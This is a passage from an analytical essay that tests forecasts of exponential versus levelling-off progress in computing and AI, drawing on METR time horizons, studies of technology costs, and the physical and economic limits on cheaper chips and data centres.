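| Speed of intercontinental travel, 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 13 years |

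Moore's law implies improvement of 41% a year, which is far faster than these rates. The gap is a good reason to doubt that cars or power stations will improve at the same pace. It is weaker evidence that chips will slow down, because chips had already improved faster than these rates for half a century when he wrote.

Chips also differ from his other examples because shrinking transistors improved speed, cost and energy use together for decades. A transistor that is 30% shorter and 30% narrower takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. Corn and steel offer no comparable change. Reactor builders tried to save money by making reactors bigger, but Grubler found that the extra complexity cancelled the savings.

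Koomey and colleagues contrast reactors, which workers assemble on site over many years, with mass-produced goods such as solar panels, which became much cheaper while reactors became more expensive. Chips are also mass-produced. A factory that makes millions of identical chips can find and correct a fault within weeks, whereas a reactor builder may wait a decade to apply a lesson. Even so, chip companies needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace of improvement.

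These advantages apply only to the chip. A data centre also needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, which depend on technologies that improve at Smil's slower rates. Liu and colleagues note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are now investing in nuclear power to supply their data centres. Part of the future cost of computing may therefore depend on whether Western companies can learn to build reactors more cheaply.

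## How predictions of continued growth and of levelling off have fared

Critics of the singularity cite flight and nuclear power, while its defenders cite chips. Because each side picks its own examples, a fairer test is to check how well simple rules would have forecast progress across a large set of technologies.

### Tests on dozens of technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

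The two most relevant rules here are Moore's law and Wright's law. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Planners assumed this pattern for reactors. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only by a small margin.

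Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If total production to date is x = A·e^(gt) and cost is proportional to x^(−b), then cost is proportional to e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of b·g. The forecasts differ when the growth of production speeds up or slows down. In the extreme case where factories make the same number of chips every year, total production takes longer and longer to double, so cost falls ever more slowly under Wright's law but keeps falling at the old pace under Moore's law. Annual production rarely fell much in these data, so they provide little evidence about which law would hold if demand for computing stalled.

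Nagy and colleagues also tested a rule of Nordhaus's that combines Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. S-curves carry a similar risk because they require estimating an extra number, the ceiling. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Moore's and Wright's laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging their forecasts gives little protection against error.

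### How fast the errors grow

How far ahead can anyone trust such a forecast? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answered this with 53 technologies and a model called a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock. Each year's change starts from the cost actually reached, so shocks accumulate and nothing pulls the cost back to an old trend line. For a forecast τ years ahead from m yearly changes, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

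τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from unavoidable future shocks. The second comes from estimating the trend with limited data, and it dominates when the forecast is much longer than the record. With five yearly changes, a 20-year forecast gives 20 + 80 = 100. With 40 yearly changes, it gives 20 + 10 = 30. Real squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

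The result for transistors is encouraging for Kurzweil. In the 38 years of data that Farmer and Lafond used, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year. At that rate, it would fall about 22,000-fold in 20 years. Given their estimates of the size and clustering of the shocks, the typical error in that forecast is a factor of about six in either direction. Costs falling at that rate drop sixfold in under four years, so transistors would typically reach the forecast cost less than four years early or late.

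This calculation assumes that the future resembles the past, and the sample makes that assumption look safer than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the middle of that period could not have known which ones to remove. They therefore found that trends held up well among technologies that turned out to improve. Even among these, progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, though the evidence for this appears only in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, where data are scarce.

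Neither study tested a rule with a ceiling, so neither shows that exponentials forecast better than S-curves. Research on product performance has compared the two more directly. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported in 2005 that many technologies do not follow a single S-curve, and that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), and compared it with eight others on 25 technologies in six markets. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional smooth curves. The researchers also found that Moore's law did not hold for all technologies, even within one market.

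Sood and colleagues designed the winning model themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing. If many technologies do improve in steps, both sides in the singularity debate can easily misread a graph, mistaking a wait between steps for a ceiling or a recent jump for explosive growth. Sood and colleagues also found that more competitors meant smaller steps and longer waits, the opposite of what people usually expect from competition.

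### Solar power and the forecasts of a plateau

The best-known failure to foresee continued growth concerns solar power, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) covers in its yearly projections, the *World Energy Outlook*. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the IEA's most progressive scenarios have vastly underestimated solar growth since 1993. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the main scenario in the 2018 edition has annual installations declining to about 90 gigawatts by 2035. The world installed roughly 600 gigawatts in 2024.

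Jonathan Koomey examined the IEA's solar projections in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Every year the IEA raised its starting point to the latest actual figure, but still drew a nearly flat line from there.

In the IEA's defence, these lines show a scenario that assumes certain government policies, not a prediction. That defence is weaker for its separate reports on renewable energy, which do contain forecasts. According to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, the agency raised its forecast for renewable growth by 76% between 2020 and 2022. It attributed the latest increase to the energy crisis and new policies.

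Simple extrapolation did better on solar prices, though it also underestimated how far they would fall. Farmer and Lafond started from a price of 82 cents per watt for solar modules in 2013 and expected it to keep falling by about 10% a year. That implies about 27 cents in 2024, when modules actually sold for around 10 cents on the world market. The error is large but within the 95% range their model gives for an 11-year forecast. Tsai and colleagues compared forecasts for six energy technologies and found that the forecasts also underestimated progress in almost all of them.

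Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds the example of the United Nations' birth rate projections. In countries where births were declining, the UN repeatedly predicted that the decline would soon slow, but it continued at the same rate. Alexander chose his examples because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail. They do show that experts can make the same mistake for decades, even when each new year of data contradicts them.

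### How Modis's forecasts turned out

Theodore Modis gave dates for several predictions in his 2012 argument against the singularity. Using an S-curve, he predicted that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would level off by the late 2020s, after increasing less than eightfold. Intel's largest processor in 2012 had about 3.1 billion transistors, so his ceiling was no more than 25 billion.

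The chip industry passed that level years ago. Nvidia's Blackwell processors of 2024 have 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, or 104 billion on each. Exponential growth from 3.1 billion in 2012, doubling every two years, gives about 200 billion in 2024, which is close to the total for the joined processor and about twice the number on each piece. Blackwell is a graphics processor, whereas Modis tracked Intel's microprocessors, but that difference does not explain a ceiling that is too low by a factor of at least four.

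Modis also declared the internet boom over, at least for the time being. He put the ceiling on internet use at 72% of the population in the United States and about 67% in the European Union. Elsewhere he expected use to grow from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. More than 90% of Americans and Europeans are now online, and so are around two-thirds or more of people in the rest of the world. He did foresee that countries such as China and India would eventually need a new S-curve, but only after about a decade of slow growth. That slowdown did not happen, as people bought cheap smartphones.

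His forecast that American economic growth would slow progressively from 2013 has not held up either. Real output has since grown by about 2.5% a year, faster than in the previous 12 years, although those included two recessions.

The S-curve method has had successes too. Modis fitted a curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when some forecasters expected catastrophe. The curve levelled off in the 1990s at 2.3% of all deaths, and later data followed it closely until new drugs brought deaths down. But an epidemic suits the logistic equation unusually well because it slows as it runs out of people to infect. No comparable limit held transistor counts to eight times their 2012 level.

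### Extrapolations that failed

People who expected growth to continue have also made poor predictions. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second, the speed he thought a humanlike computer needed, before 2010. He expected programs to keep pace with hardware, which would have produced human-level AI at about that time, but it did not arrive.

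Moravec was right about the hardware and even somewhat pessimistic. In 2003, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that reached ten trillion operations per second and cost about $5 million. But no machine in 2010 had anything like human-level intelligence. He could answer that few AI researchers had a supercomputer to themselves, and he set a later date for cheap machines. Still, the forecast failed at the step from computing power to intelligence, which is the third premise of the argument for a singularity.

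Extrapolation can also fail inside the chip industry. When Intel introduced the Pentium 4 in 2000, it expected the design to reach clock speeds of 10 gigahertz. The fastest version it sold ran at 3.8 gigahertz, because the chips became too hot. Transistor counts kept rising after that, so forecasts based on Moore's law were badly wrong about clock speeds but not about transistor counts.

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) describes the failure of a broader prediction of accelerating change. Kurzweil had used Modis's list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe to argue that major changes come at ever shorter intervals. Modis fitted an exponential to the list, which implied five more milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Modis judges that nothing as important as the internet, DNA or nuclear energy appeared in those years.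 His own logistic curve puts the next milestone in 2033.

Modis is assessing his own prediction against a competing one, and there is no agreed way to decide what counts as a milestone. Many people would count the arrival of capable AI. But even by a generous standard, it is hard to find five events of that size between 2009 and 2021, so his evidence counts against the claim that history as a whole is speeding up exponentially. It is much less relevant to the cost of computing, which anyone can measure.

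Extrapolation has worked best for quantities with a long record, such as the cost of a transistor, and less well when forecasters used those quantities to predict something else. The argument for a singularity requires this second kind of prediction twice, from cheap computing to superhuman intelligence and then from that intelligence to runaway improvement. A good record for the first two premises therefore does not extend to the last two.

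### What METR measures

In 2026, both methods faced a test on AI itself, using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then has the AI attempt them all. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

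p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human working time, β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p = 1/2. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the AI completes 80% of 15-minute tasks but only 20% of four-hour ones. A one-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that the AI can replace a worker for an hour, since it fails on many shorter tasks.

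The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure is weak evidence of how well AI can do other work, such as nursing or running a company. Unlike a test score, which can't exceed 100%, the time horizon can in principle keep growing exponentially. METR originally found that the time horizon of the best AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

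### The Wharton S-curve

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged the claim of exponential growth in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's values for 15 leading AI models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean that progress had begun to slow eight months earlier.

The result depends heavily on how they measured error. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so an error of ten minutes counts the same for a model that can manage only a few seconds of work as for one that can manage two and a half hours. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR instead fits its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model.

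The researchers' curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was not meant to minimise errors in minutes. They also tested the curves only on the data used to fit them, so a good fit is little evidence of how well either curve predicts the future.

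They then offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their model, the ability of an AI system is the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. They also proved that in a simplified version, with any number of components and evenly spaced inflection points, the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point. Between the first and the last, it keeps growing but at a falling rate, because the components flatten one after another. After the last, it stays close to its ceiling.

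With three equally fast components, for example, the growth rate starts at three times that of a single component, drops to about twice, then to about the same, and finally to zero. So a chain of improvements can look exponential for a while and still end in a plateau. But the theorem assumes a fixed list of components. If researchers add another, growth can resume, and we cannot work out from the mathematics whether they will. Ge and his colleagues say that in their model, exponential growth ends only if breakthroughs stop.

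The simplified version also cannot produce acceleration, because each component's growth rate only falls. But METR's data show acceleration. In its January table, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with the seven months it had found for the whole period. The researchers' fitted model allows for this by starting the reasoning component with OpenAI's o1 models in late 2024, but then the acceleration comes from a new technology that nobody could have predicted from the earlier curve.

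### What happened after the forecast

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the Wharton fit places in early June 2025. METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and almost two hours for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The fitted curve was therefore near 100 minutes at the inflection point, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

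Later values can't be compared directly with the paper's ceiling, because METR (2026) revised its tasks in January. The revision raised GPT-5's time horizon from about 137 minutes to 214, and raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives about five hours. METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March. The best AI models had passed the adjusted ceiling by a factor of two within weeks of the paper, and by a factor of three soon afterwards.

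The original exponential was also too low. Doubling GPT-5's value over the seven months after its release in August 2025 gives about seven hours in March 2026, less than half the value for Mythos Preview. The two-component model was too low as well, since its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. The single S-curve was further off than either.

These figures are uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By January it already had few tasks left that the latest models could not do, which made it hard to tell where those models would start to fail. The figures also depend on modelling choices. METR (2026) estimated in March that counting no task as longer than eight hours would lower the 50% time horizon by 10–15%. Corrections of that size cannot reduce 12 hours to five, but they could change an estimate of the recent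 doubling time.

The data therefore reject the low ceiling but don't show which curve growth will follow next. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted steady, accelerating and saturating curves and found that the forecast depends mostly on which shape the analyst picks. The two-component model predicts a plateau from mid-2026, but this is also hard to check while METR's tasks are too easy for the strongest models.

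Alexander puts the Wharton paper first in his list of mistaken S-curves, which is a little harsh. Ge and his colleagues wrote that they aimed only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right about the fragility, but their evidence that the inflection point had already passed was unsound.

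### Guessing a trend's remaining life from its age

In May 2026, Alexander proposed a default on Astral Codex Ten for forecasters who can't tell from the data where a trend will level off. When we know nothing about what drives a trend, we should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule known as Lindy's law.

The reasoning treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case the remaining life is longer than the age so far. More generally, if a trend is a years old, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is

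a / (a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2) = 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is about 22%. He writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but under this formula seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because the probability of lasting longer falls too slowly as the duration grows.

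Any change in the shape of the trend counts as an end here, so the 22% covers a sudden acceleration as well as a plateau. Only part of it supports critics who expect AI to level off.

The answer also depends on when the trend began, and there are several reasonable choices:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Median end | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 1.7 years | 2028 | 54% |
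| Scaling of language models, 2019 | 7 years | 2033 | 22% |
| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 years | 2040 | 13% |
| Fast fall in computing costs, 1944 | 82 years | 2108 | 2% |

To choose a row, we have to decide whether reasoning models began a new trend or continued an old one, and METR and the Wharton researchers disagree about this. The rule was supposed to work without a theory of what drives progress, but we need one to set the start date.

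The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people ask about a trend when it has become famous or when they think it is slowing. Someone who hears about a boom only once newspapers cover it will tend to hear about it late, and the formula will then overestimate how much longer it will last.

We also usually know something about the process behind a trend. The recent growth in training compute has come with a roughly 3.6-fold yearly increase in spending and run length, and seven more years at that rate would mean a nearly 8,000-fold increase. That alone makes it doubtful that this part of the trend will last until 2033. Alexander agrees that forecasters who understand the process should use that knowledge first, and he offers his rule only for the part they don't understand.

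### The rule applied to flight in 1969

Just after the first moon landing, when powered flight was 66 years old, the rule would have given a median date of 2035 for the end of rising speeds and a 2/68 chance, or about 3%, of an end within two years. But the jet speed record had almost stopped rising in 1965, and no crew has flown appreciably faster than Apollo 10. Counting from Sputnik in 1957 instead gives a median date of 1981, which is closer but still too late, and a 14% chance of an end within two years.

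The rule overestimated how long flight speeds would keep rising, but one failure cannot refute a rule that gives probabilities, especially when critics picked flight because it levelled off. In 1969, computing costs had been falling fast for 25 years, so the same rule would have put the median end of that trend in 1994. Costs are still falling 57 years after 1969, an outcome that had a chance of 25/82, or about 30%, under the rule.

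Someone with specific knowledge could have predicted speeds better by using public facts that a graph of speed records doesn't show. By 1969, NASA's budget had been shrinking for three years, and engineers knew how steeply heat and fuel costs rise with speed.

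## Physical and economic limits on cheaper computing

Physicists can estimate how small a transistor can get and how little energy it can use, and analysts track what companies spend on factories and data centres. Together, this public information gives a rough idea of how far computing can improve and what might slow progress before it reaches that limit.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

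P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 70% and lower the voltage to 70% too. The capacitance also falls to 70%, and the smaller transistor can switch 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1/0.7 = 0.49 of what it was. Its area is also 0.49 of what it was, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. For about thirty years this rule, known as Dennard scaling, gave chip makers twice as many transistors per generation, each about 40% faster, at no cost in heat.

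The rule requires the voltage to keep falling, but leakage prevented that. A transistor never switches off completely. For every 60 to 100 millivolts that designers cut from the voltage at which it switches on, the current that leaks through it when it is off rises tenfold. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10% in chips with 0.1-micrometre features.

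By about 2005, designers could not lower the voltage much further. At a constant voltage, shrinking a transistor to 70% of its size and running it 1.4 times as fast does not change how much power it uses, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds but kept adding transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, over 400 times as many as the fastest Pentium 4, but runs at less than half the Pentium's clock speed.

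Engineers later reduced the leakage. In the early 2000s the industry expected leakage to account for most of a processor's power consumption by the end of the decade. That did not happen, partly because chip makers adopted a new transistor shape, the FinFET, which leaks far less. But supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts, and clock speeds have not resumed their old growth.

### Amdahl's law

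The gain from putting several processors on a chip depends on how much of a task they can share. If α is the share of the running time that k processors can divide among themselves, the task runs faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − α) + α/k)

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes how much extra processors can speed up a program. If 99% of the program's work can run in parallel, a hundred processors make it 50 times as fast, and a thousand make it 91 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than 100 times as fast, because the remaining 1% still takes as long as before.

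Real machines do worse than Amdahl's law predicts. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, points out that the formula assumes the pieces of work are equally long and take no time to hand out. One early supercomputer with 512 processors achieved only 3% of its theoretical speed on a standard test. Végh also found that, over 25 years, builders had exponentially reduced the share of work done sequentially, but he thought they needed serious improvements to reach a billion billion operations per second. The American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022.

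People with more processors also tend to take on larger problems. If the sequential part stays the same size while the parallel part grows with the machine, a thousand processors in the example can do about 990 times as much work in the same time. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point in the 1980s. It applies well to AI training, which consists mostly of multiplications that chips can do in parallel. Parallel chips have therefore made up for stalled clock speeds much better in AI than in ordinary software.

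### How small transistors can get

Silicon atoms form a crystal whose pattern repeats about every half nanometre, so transistors cannot shrink forever. Estimates of the smallest workable gate, the part that switches the current, range from 0.5 to 3 nanometres. A whole transistor is about five times as wide as its gate, so its estimated minimum width is 2.5 to 15 nanometres.

Current chips are further from this limit than their names suggest. On a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart. Reducing this spacing to 15 nanometres would fit (48/15)² ≈ 10 times as many transistors into the same area, and reducing it to 2.5 would fit about 370 times as many. But in its 2022 roadmap, the industry expected the spacing to fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037, a 1.6-fold gain in density.

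One reason for the slow progress is the difficulty of printing such fine patterns with light. The smallest half-distance between printed lines is

d = k₁ · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the machine focuses, and k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The latest models raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which lowers the limit from about 10 nanometres to 6, but they cost nearly $400 million each. Manufacturers can print finer patterns with several exposures, but every extra step adds to the price of the chip. They may therefore stop shrinking transistors because of the cost, long before they run out of atoms.

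### How little energy a calculation can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. Erasing one bit releases at least

E = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 K) this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Even the most efficient switching in current chips takes about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, roughly 35,000 times as much.

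Conventional chips cannot reach the Landauer limit. A reliable switch needs perhaps ten to a hundred times that minimum energy, and the wires use energy too. Ho and colleagues think wires now probably account for most of the power chips use. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a whole calculation with 16-bit numbers. Fetching a 16-bit number from separate memory chips takes about 500 times as much.

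To estimate the practical limit, they added up the two main costs of an operation:

E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

The first term is the energy per switch, Q, times the number of switches, N. The second is the energy used in the wires, where C is the capacitance per metre, L the length of wire per switch and V the voltage. They gave each quantity a wide range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, and drew random combinations. Their central estimate was that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. This is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

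The table shows how long each kind of improvement could continue from 2022 if density doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and energy efficiency doubles every 2 to 2.7 years, the range of recent estimates for AI chips.

| Limit | Remaining improvement | Years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Gate spacing of 38 nm (industry roadmap) | 1.6-fold | 1.3 |
| Gate spacing of 15 nm | 10-fold | 7 |
| Gate spacing of 2.5 nm | 370-fold | 17 |
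| Energy use of conventional chips | 200-fold | 15–21 |
| Landauer limit | 35,000-fold | 30–41 |

### From energy to price

The cost of electricity also limits how cheap computing can get. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became free, the combined cost of chip and electricity would fall only 11-fold. If chips also became 200 times as energy-efficient, the cost of the same amount of computing would fall by a factor of about 2,200.

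That is a rough ceiling for the price-performance of conventional chips at current electricity prices. It is generous because it leaves out the cost of chips, buildings and cooling, but cheaper electricity would raise it. A 2,200-fold improvement is about 11 doublings, which would take 19 to 30 years at the recent pace of one doubling every 1.7 to 2.7 years. Chips would therefore reach the ceiling between about 2042 and 2053. The ceiling is far above the 14-fold growth that Modis allowed for trends in general, but far below the trillionfold improvement that Kurzweil expects.

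### Ways to raise the ceiling

Lower precision offers the most immediate gain. The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so multiplying 4-bit numbers uses about a sixteenth of the energy of multiplying 16-bit ones. Some AI models work well with 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia's newer chips support them. A full switch from 16 bits to 4 could raise the 2,200-fold ceiling to about 35,000-fold. But developers can make this switch only once, and a 4-bit number can represent only 16 values, which is too few for many calculations.

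Specialised chips save energy by leaving out circuits that a task does not need. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier would. But a chip without most of that overhead could do fewer kinds of work, and their 200-fold estimate already includes part of the saving.

Stacking transistors in layers puts more of them on a chip without making them smaller. It works well for memory, but a processor gives off much more heat, and the heat from the inner layers is hard to remove. Stacking would save some energy by shortening the wires. Apart from that saving, ten layers use about ten times as much power as one, so stacking does little to overcome the energy limit.

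Only different devices could go far beyond it. Reversible circuits, for example, recover most of the energy in each switch instead of losing it as heat. The Landauer limit does not apply to them because they avoid erasing information. They save the most energy when they run slowly, and engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use them. Other candidates calculate with light or inside the memory. No company sells a general-purpose processor of any of these kinds in large numbers, so there is no rate of progress to extrapolate. Kurzweil's trillionfold improvement depends on one of them succeeding.

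### Chip factories and the memory shortage

According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. A leading-edge factory now costs $20 billion or more. Computing can still get cheaper if a factory's output grows faster than its cost. For example, if the cost doubles in four years while the computing power of the output quadruples, each unit of computing costs half as much. But the chipmaker has to sell all that output, so the market must keep growing.

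About two dozen companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but most could not keep up, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel are left. GlobalFoundries, one of the last to drop out, stopped trying in 2018. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. With so few suppliers, a delay at one company can hold up the whole industry, and buyers have little power to bargain over prices.

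The AI boom has given chip factories the growing market they need. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of the institute's findings up to November 2026, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

This growth has caused a shortage of memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which uses about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. As manufacturers switched production to it, ordinary memory also became scarce, and prices rose steeply from late 2025. In December 2025, Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, announced it would stop selling memory directly to consumers.

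However, high prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, and earlier memory shortages ended in gluts. The current shortage shows that computing costs can rise for a few years, but it provides little evidence about how cheap computing can eventually become.

### Electricity for data centres

Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of owning an H100, so paying double the usual price for it would raise a data centre's total cost by only 9%. Getting enough power soon enough is harder. If trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to an Epoch AI paper quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That is nearly twice the 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimated for all American AI data centres in 2025. Epoch AI considers power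 a more likely constraint than chips or money.

Developers can work around this by dividing a training run among several sites, or by building gas turbines or solar panels with batteries next to a data centre instead of waiting for the grid. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study, therefore finds no clear barrier before the end of the decade, though it notes that runs above a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise by then.

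The power needed for the largest AI training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year, a trend that cannot last much beyond 2030. At that rate, a single run would need about 10 gigawatts in 2030. By about 2038 it would need about 3,000 gigawatts, which is as much as the world outside AI will use on average in 2030.

### How long budgets can grow

Spending has a similar limit. The price of the hardware in the largest AI clusters has grown 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from $200 billion in 2030 to $2.6 trillion in 2034, or about 9% of what the American economy now produces in a year. Companies could justify such a cluster only if AI were already earning enormous sums.

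Long construction times may slow spending earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors will increase spending in steps and wait for the results of each. The waits get longer as projects grow. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five. The article estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

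This estimate is rough. The article gives eight months instead of a year in another passage, and it acknowledges that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The article put the growth of OpenAI's stock of computing at 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI now finds that spending on computing is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The largest data centres have doubled in capacity every seven months since August 2024. But many of these projects began before the article appeared, so they are weak evidence of how investors will behave when the next step costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

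### Epoch AI's projections and Ord's case for a slowdown

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year. The largest models of 2030 would then take about 10²⁹ operations to train, around 1,000 times as many as those of 2025. Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the answer, commissioned the study. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined four constraints: power, chip production, data and a "latency wall", the minimum time that chips need to complete each training step. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030.

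The latency wall is a modern counterpart of Amdahl's law, because chips must exchange results between steps and each exchange takes time. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki of another Epoch AI paper, runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations become inefficient on current hardware, and the wall lies near 2 × 10³¹. The run projected for 2030 would thus be five times as large as the efficient maximum but only 1/200 as large as a run at the wall. Faster connections between chips could raise both limits.

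*AI in 2030* also reports that the world's total stock of AI computing grows only 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the computing used in the largest training runs. Training runs can grow faster than the stock because a leading run used only about 2.5% of it in 2025. If both rates continued, a single run would occupy every AI chip in the world by about 2031. Training compute could therefore stay on trend until 2030 but have to slow down soon afterwards.

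The philosopher Toby Ord also expects a slowdown, but because developers will get too little for their money. Their recent gains came partly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems with checkable answers. At first this added only about 1% to the cost of training, so increasing it tenfold would raise the total by less than a tenth. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5.

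*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. For a company that already uses half its training compute for reinforcement learning, that would mean replacing each chip in a 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of the same size. The estimate relies on OpenAI charts, mostly of results on a single mathematics test, that have no numbers on the horizontal axis, so it could be wrong by a large factor. A better training method could also make it obsolete.

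In February 2026, Ord said he expected added computing to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*). He allowed that new methods might arrive in time and form a chain of S-curves. AI abilities continued to grow during 2026, which is consistent with his forecast because he expected only a small slowdown that year.

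Epoch AI projects how much computing developers will use, and Ord projects how much they will gain from it, so both could be right. But Epoch AI calls investment the largest uncertainty in its projection. If Ord is right about the gains, investors may refuse to pay for the 10²⁹-operation run even though engineers could build the data centres for it. Growing revenue would be evidence against Ord only if it came from the larger models, because companies can also earn more by selling existing abilities to more customers.

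### Whether the ceiling is too low

A ceiling is certain, but versions of the argument for a singularity differ greatly in how much computing their later premises require.

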